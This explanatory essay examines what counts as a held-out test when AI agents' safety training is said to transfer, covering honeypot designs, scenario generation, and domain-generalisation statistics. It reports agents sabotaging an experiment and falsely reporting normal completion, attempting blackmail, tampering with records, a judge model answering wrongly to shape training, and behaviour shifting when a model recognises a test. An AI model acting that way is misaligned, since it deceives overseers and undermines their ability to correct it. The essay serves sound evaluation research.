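# What counts as a held-out test when AI agents are said to have learned safe behaviour

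## What does it mean to say that an agent's safety training transfers?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and left to work through a task over many steps on its own. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* gives much the same definition. The model only reads and writes text. A program around it supplies the instructions, a description of the tools and a record of everything so far. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the program carries it out, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The full record of a run is the transcript.

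An agent's failures are actions. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simulated AI laboratory as a research agent that had objected to an experiment. In one run, it read the staff's messages, inspected the training code, and found that the code would load a cached file without checking it. It planted a file of zeros for the code to load, which cancelled the experiment, and then told the team that the run had completed normally. Most of these steps look like ordinary work on their own.

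Developers try to prevent this kind of thing by training. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict text across an enormous body of mostly human writing, and then through post-training, in which developers teach it to play a character, usually a helpful assistant. Safety training takes three main forms, and Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used all of them on Anthropic's Claude models:

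- Fine-tuning on example transcripts. The developers collect transcripts in which the assistant behaves well and adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to produce such responses.
- Reinforcement learning. The model produces its own responses in practice environments, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.
- Training on synthetic documents. A language model writes blog posts, papers, podcast transcripts and stories about how a well-behaved AI acts, and the developers train on these as if they were more pretraining text.

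No set of training cases covers everything an agent will meet. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) points out that developers cannot specify how the assistant character should behave in every situation, and that the model may fill the gaps with what it absorbed in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues think this happened with the Claude 4 models. Nearly all of those models' safety training was chat without tools, and some of the models attempted blackmail when a test cast them as agents. Developers therefore need good behaviour to carry over from the cases they trained on to cases they did not. A transfer claim is a statement that it does so for a specified range of cases.

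### What a test score can establish

The standard way to check whether a machine learning model has learned something general is to test it on data kept out of training. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* explains why with two students preparing for an exam. Ellie memorises the answers to past exams, while Irene learns the patterns and gets 90% right. Ellie does better on recycled questions but may do badly on new ones. Boston University's course notes, *Generalization*, make the same point with ten noisy measurements of a curve. A degree-nine polynomial passes through all ten, so its training error is zero, but it predicts new measurements worse than a cubic does. A perfect record on training cases therefore doesn't show whether a model has memorised them or learned the general pattern.

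Developers also have to choose between versions of a model. They use the validation set to choose and leave the test set alone until they have finished. If they choose by test score instead, the error they report can be too low. In a simulation in the Boston notes, an analyst who tries twenty variants and reports the best test score gets an error lower than any real model could achieve.

If test cases are drawn independently from one source, *P*, the share in which the agent misbehaves estimates *R*, the probability that it misbehaves on a case from *P*. If it never misbehaves in 300 cases, we can say with 95% confidence that *R* is below 1%. This is a strong result about *P*, but standard statistical theory supports no conclusion about cases from another source without a further assumption about how the two sources are related.

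Transfer claims about agents nearly always need such an assumption, and there is some reason to think safety needs a stronger one than skill does. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained agents to imitate a teacher on some tasks and measured how far the agents departed from the teacher on others. One teacher did the tasks safely and the other ignored safety. The settings were a linear control problem, a simulated quadcopter, and a Llama language model doing customer-management work. The agents copied both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks they had considerably more trouble copying the safe one.

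The proposed explanation is that the correct action can change more sharply from task to task when safety is required than when it is ignored. The Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity as the largest ratio of the change in the correct solution to the change in the task. When it is high, the solution to one task is a poor guide to the solution of a similar one. Slutzky and colleagues prove that safety requirements raise this constant in many cases of linear control; for language models, the argument rests on the experiment. Either way, an agent's competence on new tasks does not show that it handles them safely.

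One difficulty with this formalism is that it counts every task outside the training set as unseen. If Θ is the set of all tasks and Θ<sub>train</sub> the tasks in training, the unseen tasks are Θ \ Θ<sub>train</sub>. That set includes both a task that differs from a training task only in a file name and a task in a different industry with different tools.

### The agentic misalignment tests

Aengus Lynch and colleagues released the agentic misalignment tests with Anthropic in 2025. The tests are honeypots, scenarios that offer the agent a tempting way to misbehave. Inspect Evals' *Agentic Misalignment* documents a public version ported to the UK government's open collection of model tests.

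In the blackmail scenario, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company called SummitBridge. The system message, which holds the standing instructions, sets Alex's goal (by default, to serve American interests), describes an email tool, and provides a "secret scratchpad" for reasoning. The user message contains an instruction to deal with the inbox, followed by the emails. The model can infer from them that an executive who is having an affair is about to have it replaced. It can accept the replacement, object through proper channels, or threaten to expose him. In a second scenario, the model can leak confidential information, and in a third, it can block a rescue from a fire in a data centre.

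The experimenter can vary the goal, how openly the prompt states it, and the threat (replacement, restriction or none). Much of the remaining text is fixed. In *Prism*, a study of how this test works, Thomson reports that a sentence praising independent work appears word for word in all three scenarios.

The set-up involves surprisingly little action for a test of agents. The prompt describes an email tool, but no program runs it. The model writes a single reply, with any emails included as text. The judge, a second language model, then decides whether the reply was harmful. The blackmail rate is the share of harmful replies over repeated runs.

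That rate depends on what the scorer can detect. Thomson describes two measures: the judge's verdict on whether the model threatened the executive, and a stricter one that also requires the word "blackmail" or "leverage" in the email. Small changes to the prompt led GPT-4.1 to use indirect methods, such as asking an ally to apply the pressure, and both measures missed them. A lower score can therefore mean that the misbehaviour took a different form. The rate also varies between implementations. Over ten runs, Claude Opus 4 had a rate of 0.9 in the port, against 0.96 in the original work, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 0.3 against 0.65. With so few runs, chance may explain part of the gap.

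The name "agentic misalignment" also doesn't always refer to the same scenarios. The three honeypots of Kutasov and colleagues are blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for crimes, and only blackmail is also in the port. A reader who sees that a model "scores zero on agentic misalignment" should ask which scenarios were in the set.

### How a scenario gets made

Writing such scenarios by hand takes researchers a lot of time, and language models now do much of the writing. An invented example shows the stages.

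A developer has a principle document, also called a constitution or model spec, which states how the model should behave. One sentence in it requires the agent to report its own errors to the people who rely on its work. The developer gives the document to a generator model, the language model that will write the scenarios, and asks for situations that make this requirement hard to follow. One suggestion is an agent that discovers its own mistake just before a deadline and can edit the record that would reveal it. This plot, including what tempts the agent and how it can fail, defines a scenario family.

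The developer then writes a template with a fixed system message, tools for reading files, writing files and sending email, and slots for the company, the report, the deadline and the mistake. The generator model fills the slots. In one instance, the agent is called Tern and works for a firm that stores vaccines. The monthly temperature report is due at five o'clock, and four hours of readings are missing because Tern paused the logger. The model under study plays Tern. It opens the log, finds the gap, and either copies in the previous night's readings or writes to the quality manager. If the tools are simulated, another model writes the log and the manager's reply. Finally, a judge reads the transcript and decides whether the agent entered a reading that no sensor took.

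The case as described so far could be used for training or for testing. The developer can train on it by keeping the transcripts in which Tern owns up, perhaps having a model improve them, and fine-tuning on the result. The developer can also use it as a test by counting the verdicts.

Real pipelines look much like this. To produce training data, Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude the constitution and a summary of the behaviour that worried them, and asked it for relevant principles. For each principle, Claude wrote types of prompt, then scenarios, then the messages themselves. It then rewrote the prompts, answered them with part of the constitution in view, and rewrote the answers to fit the constitution better. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a testing tool that takes a description of a behaviour, identifies what to look for, generates scenarios, runs them and passes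 the transcripts to a judge. In one configuration, the tool writes ten base scenarios and four variations of each. That makes fifty instances but at most ten scenario families, so treating them as fifty independent draws overstates how much the test covers.

The results depend on which models simulate the user and tools and which model judges the transcripts. In Bloom, one model simulates both the user and the tools. When Gupta and colleagues tested a model with a planted quirk, it scored about six points apart from the ordinary version on a ten-point scale with Claude Opus 4.1 in that role, and about one point apart with GPT-5. Judges also vary in how closely they match human scores. The best of eleven reached a correlation of 0.86 on 40 transcripts, which is good, but a judge's own tendencies could still affect its scores.

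Training and test can have something in common at every stage:

| Stage | What training and test could share |
|---|---|
| Principle document | The same sentence inspires the training scenarios and the test scenarios, or supplies the judge's criteria |
| Template | The same fixed text, tools or order of events surrounds different names and figures |
| Generator model | One model writes both sets and brings the same stock plots, names and phrasing to each |
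| Instance | The same case, or a light paraphrase of it, turns up in both sets |
| Agent transcript | One model simulates the users and tools in both, or transcripts from the test end up in later training data |
| Judge | The model that selected the good training examples also marks the test |

Some overlap between training and test is harmless, and some is intended, because a developer who trains an agent on a principle wants to know whether the agent follows it. Overlap becomes leakage when information about the test reaches training and raises the score even though the agent has not learned what the developer claims.

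### Trained on A, safe on B, therefore safe on C

In a transfer claim, developers train an agent on A, observe that it behaves safely on B, and conclude that it will behave safely on C.

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) claims that safe behaviour learned on 55 file-system tasks transfers to "unseen tool domains" in general. It tests this on eight other tool domains, including Notion, GitLab and Reddit, with no adaptation to any of them. Attacks in these domains succeeded 41.0 to 63.4% of the time against the unmodified agents, and 0.0 to 6.8% of the time with the proposed defence. (Some of the defences compared store safety experience instead of training the model, but the inference is the same.) This is an impressive result for the eight domains tested. Support for the wider claim depends more on the number of domains than on the number of tasks, and two of the eight, Shopping and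 Shopping Admin, seem closely related.

Other claims of transfer are narrower because they specify what changed between training and testing. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports that safety learned by reinforcement learning carries over to new instances, to scenarios with different documents and tool expressions but the same underlying rules, and to new wordings of what the agent has permission to do. Such claims are easier to support but cover fewer situations.

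The step from B to C fails when B resembles A in a way that C does not. Suppose the developer trains on thousands of Tern-like cases and tests on 300 fresh ones from the same template. An agent that has learned to be open about its mistakes will pass, but so will one that has only learned to email the manager whenever a log has a gap. The second agent relies on a shortcut, a surface feature that predicts the right answer in the data but not in the world. Adding more cases from the same template will not distinguish the two agents. If C is "the agent is honest about its errors", the test has to include errors that do not look like gaps in a log.

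C is usually broader than B because developers want safe conduct in deployments they cannot list in advance, with tools that may not exist yet, while a test has to consist of a finite number of cases that a judge can mark. Deployment also differs from any simulation. Lynch and colleagues argue that a simulated failure should change one's view of deployment risk only if a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and the model behaves in the audit as it would outside one. The second condition is doubtful if the model recognises the test. Both conditions apply equally to simulated good behaviour. Poor transfer from benchmarks to the real world is an old problem in machine learning, and Hardt (2025) counts it among the field's standing troubles in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

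Developers can reasonably claim more than B. Every test supports some inference beyond its own cases, and a safety result that covered only those cases would be of little use. Kutasov and colleagues try to support a broader inference by using training data that differs from the tests. One of their training sets consists of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, whereas in the honeypots the AI faces the dilemma itself and has to act. They argue that because the two look so different, improvement on the honeypots is better evidence of general learning than the same improvement after training on near copies would be. This reasoning is sound as far as the differences go. The chats and honeypots differ greatly in format and in who has to act, but much less in subject. The pipeline for the chats began with a summary of the worrying behaviour, a model willing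 to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and the blackmail test is designed to detect that same behaviour.

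## How different from training must a test be to count as unseen?

Whether a test is held out depends on what the developer wants to conclude from it. The 300 fresh Tern cases are held out for a claim about gaps in temperature logs at new firms, but hardly for a claim about honesty in general.

Researchers often make vague claims that an agent generalizes. In *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe three agents that count as generalizable on different grounds. One handles objects in various indoor rooms, another does so indoors and outdoors, and a third copes with travel, information and shopping websites. They want researchers to say where each claim falls in a hierarchy, such as web tasks, then travel, then ticket booking.

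### Four levels of generality

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Agents That Matter* that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out set should differ from the training set. They distinguish four levels of generality and surveyed 17 agent benchmarks, the standard test sets that developers use to compare agents, to see how many had an adequate held-out set for their level.

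| Level | What the agent should be able to do | What to hold out | Benchmarks with an adequate held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | More problems of the same kind, such as US grade-school maths | Samples from the same distribution | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | One task, such as booking a flight, even after the website changes | Samples from a shifted distribution | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | Any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
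| General-purpose | Tasks in different domains, such as browsing and robotics | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Five of the 17 benchmarks had a suitable held-out set, even counting those that had only stated an intention to add one. Seven had no held-out set and no stated plan to add one.

The survey's verdicts also depend on how it interpreted each benchmark's aim. ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks, tests agents in new rooms and on new instances, but all six of its task types also occur in training. Kapoor and colleagues classed it as domain-general, so it failed. If they had taken its aim to be competence at those six types, the same held-out set might have passed. They say they had to guess because many benchmark designers left the aim unclear, so a more modest reading of the aims would change the survey's totals somewhat.

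Kapoor and colleagues' main case study is WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on clones of six websites. In 2024 an agent called STeP led its leaderboard with 35.8% accuracy, more than ten percentage points ahead of the next agent. STeP's developers had written policies by hand for the benchmark's tasks. To find a user's profile on the Reddit clone, for example, the agent adds "/user/" and the user's name to the web address. This would fail if the site changed its addresses, and it would not work on most other sites. Kapoor and colleagues don't blame the developers, who meant to build policies for tasks they knew in advance. But a company choosing an agent from the leaderboard could easily expect 35.8% accuracy on the web at large. A test with new tasks on unfamiliar websites would have exposed the problem. Kapoor and colleagues did not run one, but they expect that STeP's accuracy would fall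 drastically.

The WebArena tasks were not unseen for STeP, even if none entered its training data, because its programmers knew the tasks. Similarly, a developer who reads a safety test's honeypots and then adds a suitable rule to the agent's standing instructions has, in effect, trained the agent on them.

### Have benchmarks improved since 2024?

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied a checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks. One item was whether the benchmark has a safeguard against test material entering training data, such as a private test set. Three of the ten passed. BIRD and SWE-Lancer keep private test sets, and MLE-bench's designers ran experiments to measure contamination. Passing is little evidence of the level of the hold-out, since a private test can consist entirely of near copies of public cases.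 Zhu and colleagues also seem to disagree with Kapoor and colleagues about GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Kapoor and colleagues record a held-out set of 300 questions, while Zhu and colleagues found no safeguard, perhaps because having a separate test set is not the same as protecting it.

For safety benchmarks, the evidence is even less direct. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 agent safety benchmarks and coded each on six aspects of its design, but did not code whether it had a held-out set. They found that none of the 40 has robustness as its main subject, a category that includes whether an agent behaves consistently in equivalent situations. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, sorted 210 AI safety benchmarks by the kind of risk they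 address. Only five fell into the group that includes distribution shift, while 170 test for predefined risks with predetermined triggers.

Readers often cannot tell which cases a result covers. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, a 2026 audit, examined eight papers on agent benchmarks and four on older, static ones. The four papers on static benchmarks all got full marks for identifying the version and subset of the data. The eight on agent benchmarks all got half marks, several for statements like "we evaluate on the test set".

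I suspect

 that a count like the one from 2024 would look no better for safety benchmarks, but these reviews do not settle it.

Many safety tests come without a training set. The agentic misalignment tests, for instance, consist only of scenarios and a way of scoring them. Whether they are held out depends on what a particular developer trained on. Kapoor and colleagues say benchmark designers should prevent shortcuts, since checking every agent is harder. But in safety training, the developer chooses the training data, often after the test has appeared, and only the developer can say how that data relates to the test.

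### Held out on which factor?

"Task" and "domain" are too coarse for this purpose. An agent can face a new task that contains an old temptation, or an old task with new tools. A more precise definition starts by describing each case *x* with a vector of factors:

*f*(*x*) = (scenario family, tools, horizon, principle, generator model, judge)

Horizon is the length of the task, and principle is the part of the principle document that the case puts under pressure. For any set of cases *S*, let *V<sub>k</sub>*(*S*) be all the values that factor *k* takes in *S*. A test set *B* is held out from a training set *A* on factor *k* if

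*V<sub>k</sub>*(*A*) ∩ *V<sub>k</sub>*(*B*) = ∅,

that is, if no value of the factor in the test occurs in training. A test can then be held out on tools, or on scenario family and judge, but never simply "held out".

The definition leaves some decisions to the developer, including how finely to divide the values. Renaming the email tool does not make it a meaningfully different tool, but replacing it with a staff chat system might. Each case usually has several tools, and a strict reading requires that none of them appear in training. Horizon is a quantity, so it needs bands, such as more than 50 steps when no training case exceeds 15. The developer should make these decisions before running the test, because afterwards it is tempting to choose whichever divisions make the result look better.

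A test can also combine familiar parts in a new way. If the training set contains blackmail by email and sabotage in code, an agent tested on sabotage by email has seen both the scenario family and the tool in training, but not together.

Six factors are not always enough. Li and colleagues classify benchmarks by whether the pressure to misbehave comes from a user's request, instructions planted in the environment, incentives in the task, the agent's own tendencies, or other agents. They warn that a model that refuses harmful requests from users may still obey planted instructions. When they compared twelve models on four benchmarks, the models' safety rankings showed almost no agreement across benchmarks (Kendall's *W* was 0.10, on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement). Four benchmarks are too few to establish much, but a developer whose claim covers several sources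 of pressure should add the source of pressure to the vector as a seventh factor.

Here is how the definition applies to an invented test of the agent trained on Tern's cases:

| Factor | Training | Test | Held out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario family | The agent causes a gap in a record and can fill it before a deadline | The agent orders too much stock and a colleague gets the blame | Yes |
| Tools | Read files, write files, send email | Purchasing system, staff chat | Yes |
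| Horizon | 5–15 steps | 6–12 steps | No |
| Principle | Report your own errors to those who rely on your work | The same sentence | No |
| Generator model | Model G | Model G | No |
| Judge | Model J | Model J | No |

Suppose the agent hides its mistake in 40% of test runs before safety training and in 2% afterwards. This supports the claim that openness about errors carries over to one new plot with new tools, in short tasks written by G and marked by J. It is better evidence than the 300 Tern cases could provide. But if G tends to include a kindly manager who has asked to hear about problems, the agent may have learned to admit mistakes only when such a manager is present.

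If the rate stays at 40%, the developer can't tell whether the new plot or the new tools are responsible, because both were introduced together. Running the old plot with the new tools would help to separate their effects.

### What is known about shifts between groups

Machine learning researchers have studied the same structure under the name of domain generalization. A domain here is a group of cases with a common origin, such as the tissue slides from one hospital. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with groups of this kind, treat the data as a mixture:

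*P* = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *q<sub>d</sub>* *P<sub>d</sub>*

where *P<sub>d</sub>* is the distribution of cases in domain *d* and *q<sub>d</sub>* is that domain's share. In domain generalization, the test contains domains that are absent from training. In a subpopulation shift, the domains are familiar but their shares change. For an agent, *d* would be a combination of factor values.

Subpopulation shifts are easy to overlook in safety tests. If 95% of the training cases involve email and 5% involve code, the agent may have learned little about code even though code is not held out. If it then fails on code, a test with the same proportions will barely show this in the average score. For such shifts, Koh and colleagues look at the worst-performing group as well as the average.

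The 1% bound from 300 clean cases no longer applies when the groups are new. Suppose the 300 cases are 30 runs in each of ten scenario families, and that 30 runs are enough to reveal a family in which the agent misbehaves. If the families are drawn at random from the pool the agent will meet later, ten clean families show only, at 95% confidence, that the agent misbehaves in at most 26% of the pool (0.74<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.05). This bound is optimistic, because the families a generator model produces are not a random sample of those in deployment.

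*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common testbed for methods meant to help models cope with new domains. With equally careful tuning, none of the methods beat ordinary training on the pooled data by much. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for selecting the final model. The usual warning against selecting a model by its test score applies to whole domains too. If a developer picks the version of an agent with the lowest blackmail rate, the blackmail family is no longer held out, even if no blackmail case was in the training data.

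### Three ways to decide that a test is out-of-distribution

Many researchers call a test out-of-distribution (OOD) instead of saying what they held out. They base this label on where the test cases came from, how much those cases differ from the training data, or whether performance drops, and each of these criteria can mislead.

*ATBench* is a 2026 benchmark of agent transcripts for testing safety evaluators, models that judge whether an agent behaved safely. Its developers trained an evaluator on transcripts from their own generation engine. They call ATBench in-distribution because the same engine produced it, and R-Judge, a benchmark of real agent records, out-of-distribution. *AgentDoG* (2026), which presents another safety evaluator, describes ATBench as a "held-out evaluation set", although that evaluator's training data came from the same synthesis pipeline as ATBench. Both descriptions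 are defensible because ATBench's transcripts were kept out of the training data, but the process that generated them was also used to produce that data.

Test data can come from a different source than the training data and still have similar content. In *DRAFT* (2026), evaluators trained on a dataset called ASSEBench did well on another, R-Judge. The paper attributes this to the two datasets having very similar transcripts and risks, which makes the test "closer to in-distribution evaluation". When the training data came from a third dataset, AuraGen, an ordinarily fine-tuned evaluator nearly collapsed on ASSEBench. Both tests are equally out-of-distribution if judged only by where the data came from.

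**Measured distance.** The developers of *SafeMCP* (2026), a defence for agents, say that their training and test sets share only the environment in which the agent operates. To check, they count *n*-grams, runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens:

*R<sub>N</sub>* = (*N*-grams in the test instructions that also occur in training) / (all *N*-grams in the test instructions) × 100%

The rates for runs of seven and thirteen words were negligible, which is good evidence against copying but much weaker evidence that the situations are new. Two instances of a template can have the same plot and share no 13-word run if at least one word differs in every stretch of thirteen. Two quite different cases can also look alike because they share a long block of standard instructions. Other measures compare meaning instead of wording, but someone still has to choose which similarities count and how different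 the cases must be.

A drop in performance on new cases does not prove that they differ from training in a way that matters, because they may simply be harder. The lack of a drop is also hard to interpret. In *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), three agents attempted a public case and a freshly generated one from each of 41 task families, and every agent scored at least as well on the fresh cases. The fresh cases may have been slightly easier, and the best agents were so close to full marks that there was little room for a difference either way.

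Koh and colleagues describe a better comparison, in which a second model is trained on the test domain and then tested there. If it also does badly, the domain is hard. For safety, the developer should at least report how often the agent misbehaved on the same test before safety training, and whether the trained agent can still do its work. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the tasks in one part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Such an agent would also pass most honeypots, and its safety score would never drop.

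Defining OOD by performance would also make the transfer claim circular. If a test is OOD only when the agent does worse on it, no agent can stay equally safe out of distribution, because its success would show that the test was in-distribution. The explanation in *DRAFT* avoids this by citing similarities that one could check without running the evaluator. Koh and colleagues selected datasets on which the shift hurt performance, which makes sense for a collection meant for studying such shifts. But a developer who wants to show that safety transfers has to decide what is new before looking at the score. Provenance, recorded factor by factor, is the best basis for that decision, with measured distance as a check for copies.

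### Hasn't a pretrained model seen everything already?

A more basic objection is that no scenario family is unseen and that talk of held-out tests is out of date. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the line between in-domain and out-of-domain data blurs as pretraining data grows towards a considerable share of the internet, and that commercial developers often do not disclose their sources. Yu and colleagues add that models may have seen nominally held-out test items in training. Even a model that has not seen the items has surely read about blackmail, falsified records and colleagues who take the blame.

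A transfer claim concerns the effect of safety training, so the test should be compared with the safety-training data rather than with everything the model saw in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues similarly define generalizability as performance on scenarios absent from an agent's fine-tuning data. By their definition, an agent fine-tuned on Delta's booking site has generalized if it can also use Frontier's, whatever it read about airlines in pretraining. The developer can measure the effect of safety training by running the same test before and after it. Both versions of the model have the same pretraining, so the difference in their misbehaviour rates is what the safety training changed. Reading about a situation also doesn't ensure that a model will behave well in it. Some of the Claude 4 models attempted blackmail, for example, although they had presumably read plenty about it.

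This reply works only if "safety-training data" includes everything the developer added to make the model safe, even synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs mixed into pretraining. The reply also fails if the test itself was in the pretraining data. Safety training might then teach the model to act on its recognition of the test, and the resulting change would look like general learning in the before-and-after comparison.

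The objection still has some force against broader claims. Safety training may work largely by drawing out ideas about good conduct that the model picked up in pretraining. This would still be real transfer, and probably a useful kind, but it might not extend to situations those ideas don't cover. A developer cannot use a test built from familiar human plots to determine how the agent will behave in a situation that nobody has written about.

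## How do safety gains change as tests move away from the training data?

A developer can find out how far safety training carries by running the same trained agent on several tests, some close to the training cases and others remote from them. Agents fail some tests more often than others to begin with, so it helps to express each gain as the share of misbehaviour that training removed:

*G* = 1 − *r*<sub>after</sub> / *r*<sub>before</sub>

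Here *r*<sub>before</sub> and *r*<sub>after</sub> are the misbehaviour rates on one test before and after safety training. A fall from 40% to 10% and a fall from 4% to 1% both give *G* = 0.75. On tests far from the training data, *G* should stay high if the agent has learned something general and shrink towards zero if it has only learned the training plots. The few teams that have made roughly this comparison got quite different results.

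### Near copies of the test, and advice to users

Kutasov and colleagues began with training data that closely resembled their three honeypot tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted, totalling about 30 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read). Despite the resemblance, fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts cut its average misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

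They then kept the same kind of scenario and improved the responses. They generated these with extra instructions in the system message, for instance that the assistant is deeply opposed to deception and leaves final decisions to humans, and removed the instructions before training. In the resulting responses, the assistant tended to reason openly about its values instead of just ignoring the temptation. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

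The advice chats, in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only comments, achieved the same result with 3 million tokens. Here too, the responses mattered most. When the researchers left out the last step, in which Claude rewrites each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%. When they left out the rewriting of the users' messages, it was 2%, which is within the margin of error.

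| Training data | Before improving the responses | After improving them |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots, close to the test (about 30 million tokens) | 15% | 3% |
| Advice to users, further from the test (3 million tokens) | 19% | about 1% |

The datasets in the two rows differ in size and in how the researchers improved the responses, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the results differ far more across each row than down each column, so on these honeypots, what the assistant said in the training data mattered more than how close the data was to the test.

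Closeness did matter when Kutasov and colleagues ran a more distant test, an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. The advice model had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on 30 and 85 million tokens of honeypots. Someone who saw only the honeypot results would have judged the advice model and the larger honeypot model about equally safe.

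This is why Kutasov and colleagues call training near the test risky. They regard blackmail in the honeypot as a symptom of a much broader problem. Training on near copies of it can remove the symptom without fixing the problem, and the developer then loses a way of noticing the problem. They think this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models that Anthropic trained on synthetic honeypots. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations unlike that training. The models also differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence than this comparison.

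They do think it is sensible to train on exactly the cases one cares about when the problem is narrow, such as one specific trick for getting around a model's safeguards. The developer is then making a narrow claim, and a test close to the training data is enough to support it.

### Documents, stories and unused tools

Synthetic documents are further from the honeypots in format than advice chats are, since many contain no conversation. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and then on generic chat data so that it could hold a conversation. With a large set that emphasised the stories, blackmail fell from 65% to 19% (*G* = 0.71). The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations with users. We can't tell which method is better by comparing the 19% with the advice model's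 1%, because the starting models were different and the 1% is an average over three honeypots.

Kutasov and colleagues think such remote material helps because it changes what the model falls back on where safety training has gaps, which otherwise includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one check, they changed the name of the AI in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI was called Claude than when it had another, randomly chosen name. Changing only the name seems to have moved the scenario away from the safety training, so comparing plot and tools may not be enough to measure distance.

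Giving a model tools can have a similar effect. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the assumption that good behaviour carries over to new situations from the assumption that it carries over when developers connect the model to tools and let it act. It cites an experiment in which standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

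Kutasov and colleagues tried to narrow this gap with little extra effort. They took reinforcement learning environments in which a user makes a harmful request, left the user's message unchanged, and added tool definitions and more varied system messages. The tools were never useful for the request. Misbehaviour on the honeypots still fell slightly faster during training than with the plain chat environments, and the difference was statistically significant. Since the tools and the system messages changed together, the experiment does not show how much the tools contributed.

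The developers ran most experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they say they do not fully understand why documents work better than chat data for teaching the constitution. Other laboratories may get different results because of details the developers did not think to record. They also say that Claude Opus 4.5's 0% score on the honeypots applies only to the current tests and does not guarantee the same result in other situations.

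### Four new scenario families

Lynch and colleagues looked for such situations in the summer of 2026, after Anthropic had reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. They wrote new simulated deployments, revised them until some model failed in an interesting way, and then ran twelve or thirteen models 20 times each on three of the scenarios. In one, the agent objects to an experiment in an AI laboratory, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did when it planted the file of zeros. In another, a company founder wants help hiding from investors a payment to himself. In the third, the agent discovers that its employer is overstating a safety result, and it can leak the evidence. They separately studied a fourth family of scenarios, in which a model acts as a judge and knows what its verdict will be used for.

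Anthropic has used the methods of Kutasov and colleagues on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so those models' results are evidence of how far the training generalizes. In the laboratory scenario, none of them secretly sabotaged the experiment. But Opus 4.5 blocked or altered it without permission in 8 of 20 runs and Opus 4.6 did so in 13, though both told the team each time. In the fraud scenario, Opus 4.5 tampered with company records in 2 runs and Opus 4.6 in 8, while Sonnet 4.6 never did.

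The judge experiment has the cleanest design. The judge reads a transcript in which an AI refuses an instruction on ethical grounds, and has to say whether the AI complied. The correct answer is always no. When told in the prompt that a "no" would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 answered wrongly in 74.4% of calls. When told that a "yes" would do so instead, it answered wrongly in 3.3%. The transcripts were the same in both cases, so the stated consequence must account for the difference.

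These failures refute the claim that a model that never blackmailed anyone in testing is safe as an agent in general, but they are much less useful for estimating how quickly safety gains fade. The researchers searched for scenarios that make models fail and refined several of them against Opus 4.5 in particular, so its failure rate in the laboratory scenario is not comparable with its 0% on the honeypots. With only 20 runs, 8 failures are also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 61%. Nobody ran the same models without their safety training, so *r*<sub>before</sub> is missing and *G* cannot be calculated. Safety training may still have prevented many failures in these scenarios.

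The new scenarios also differ from the old ones in motive. Kutasov and colleagues aimed the advice chats at self-interested misbehaviour, but in the laboratory and judge scenarios the models mostly seem to act on behalf of others, such as citizens under surveillance or AI systems they treat as at risk from an experiment. Training a model to reason about ethics could make this overreach more or less likely, but neither team tested this.

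Lynch and colleagues report that when Anthropic researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. Part of the apparent gain near the training data therefore seems to have depended on the model recognising the test.

### OpenAI's tests at four distances

Midtraining is an extra stage of training on selected material, between pretraining and post-training. Anthropic's document training is one version. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes another, with tests that differ from the training documents to varying degrees.

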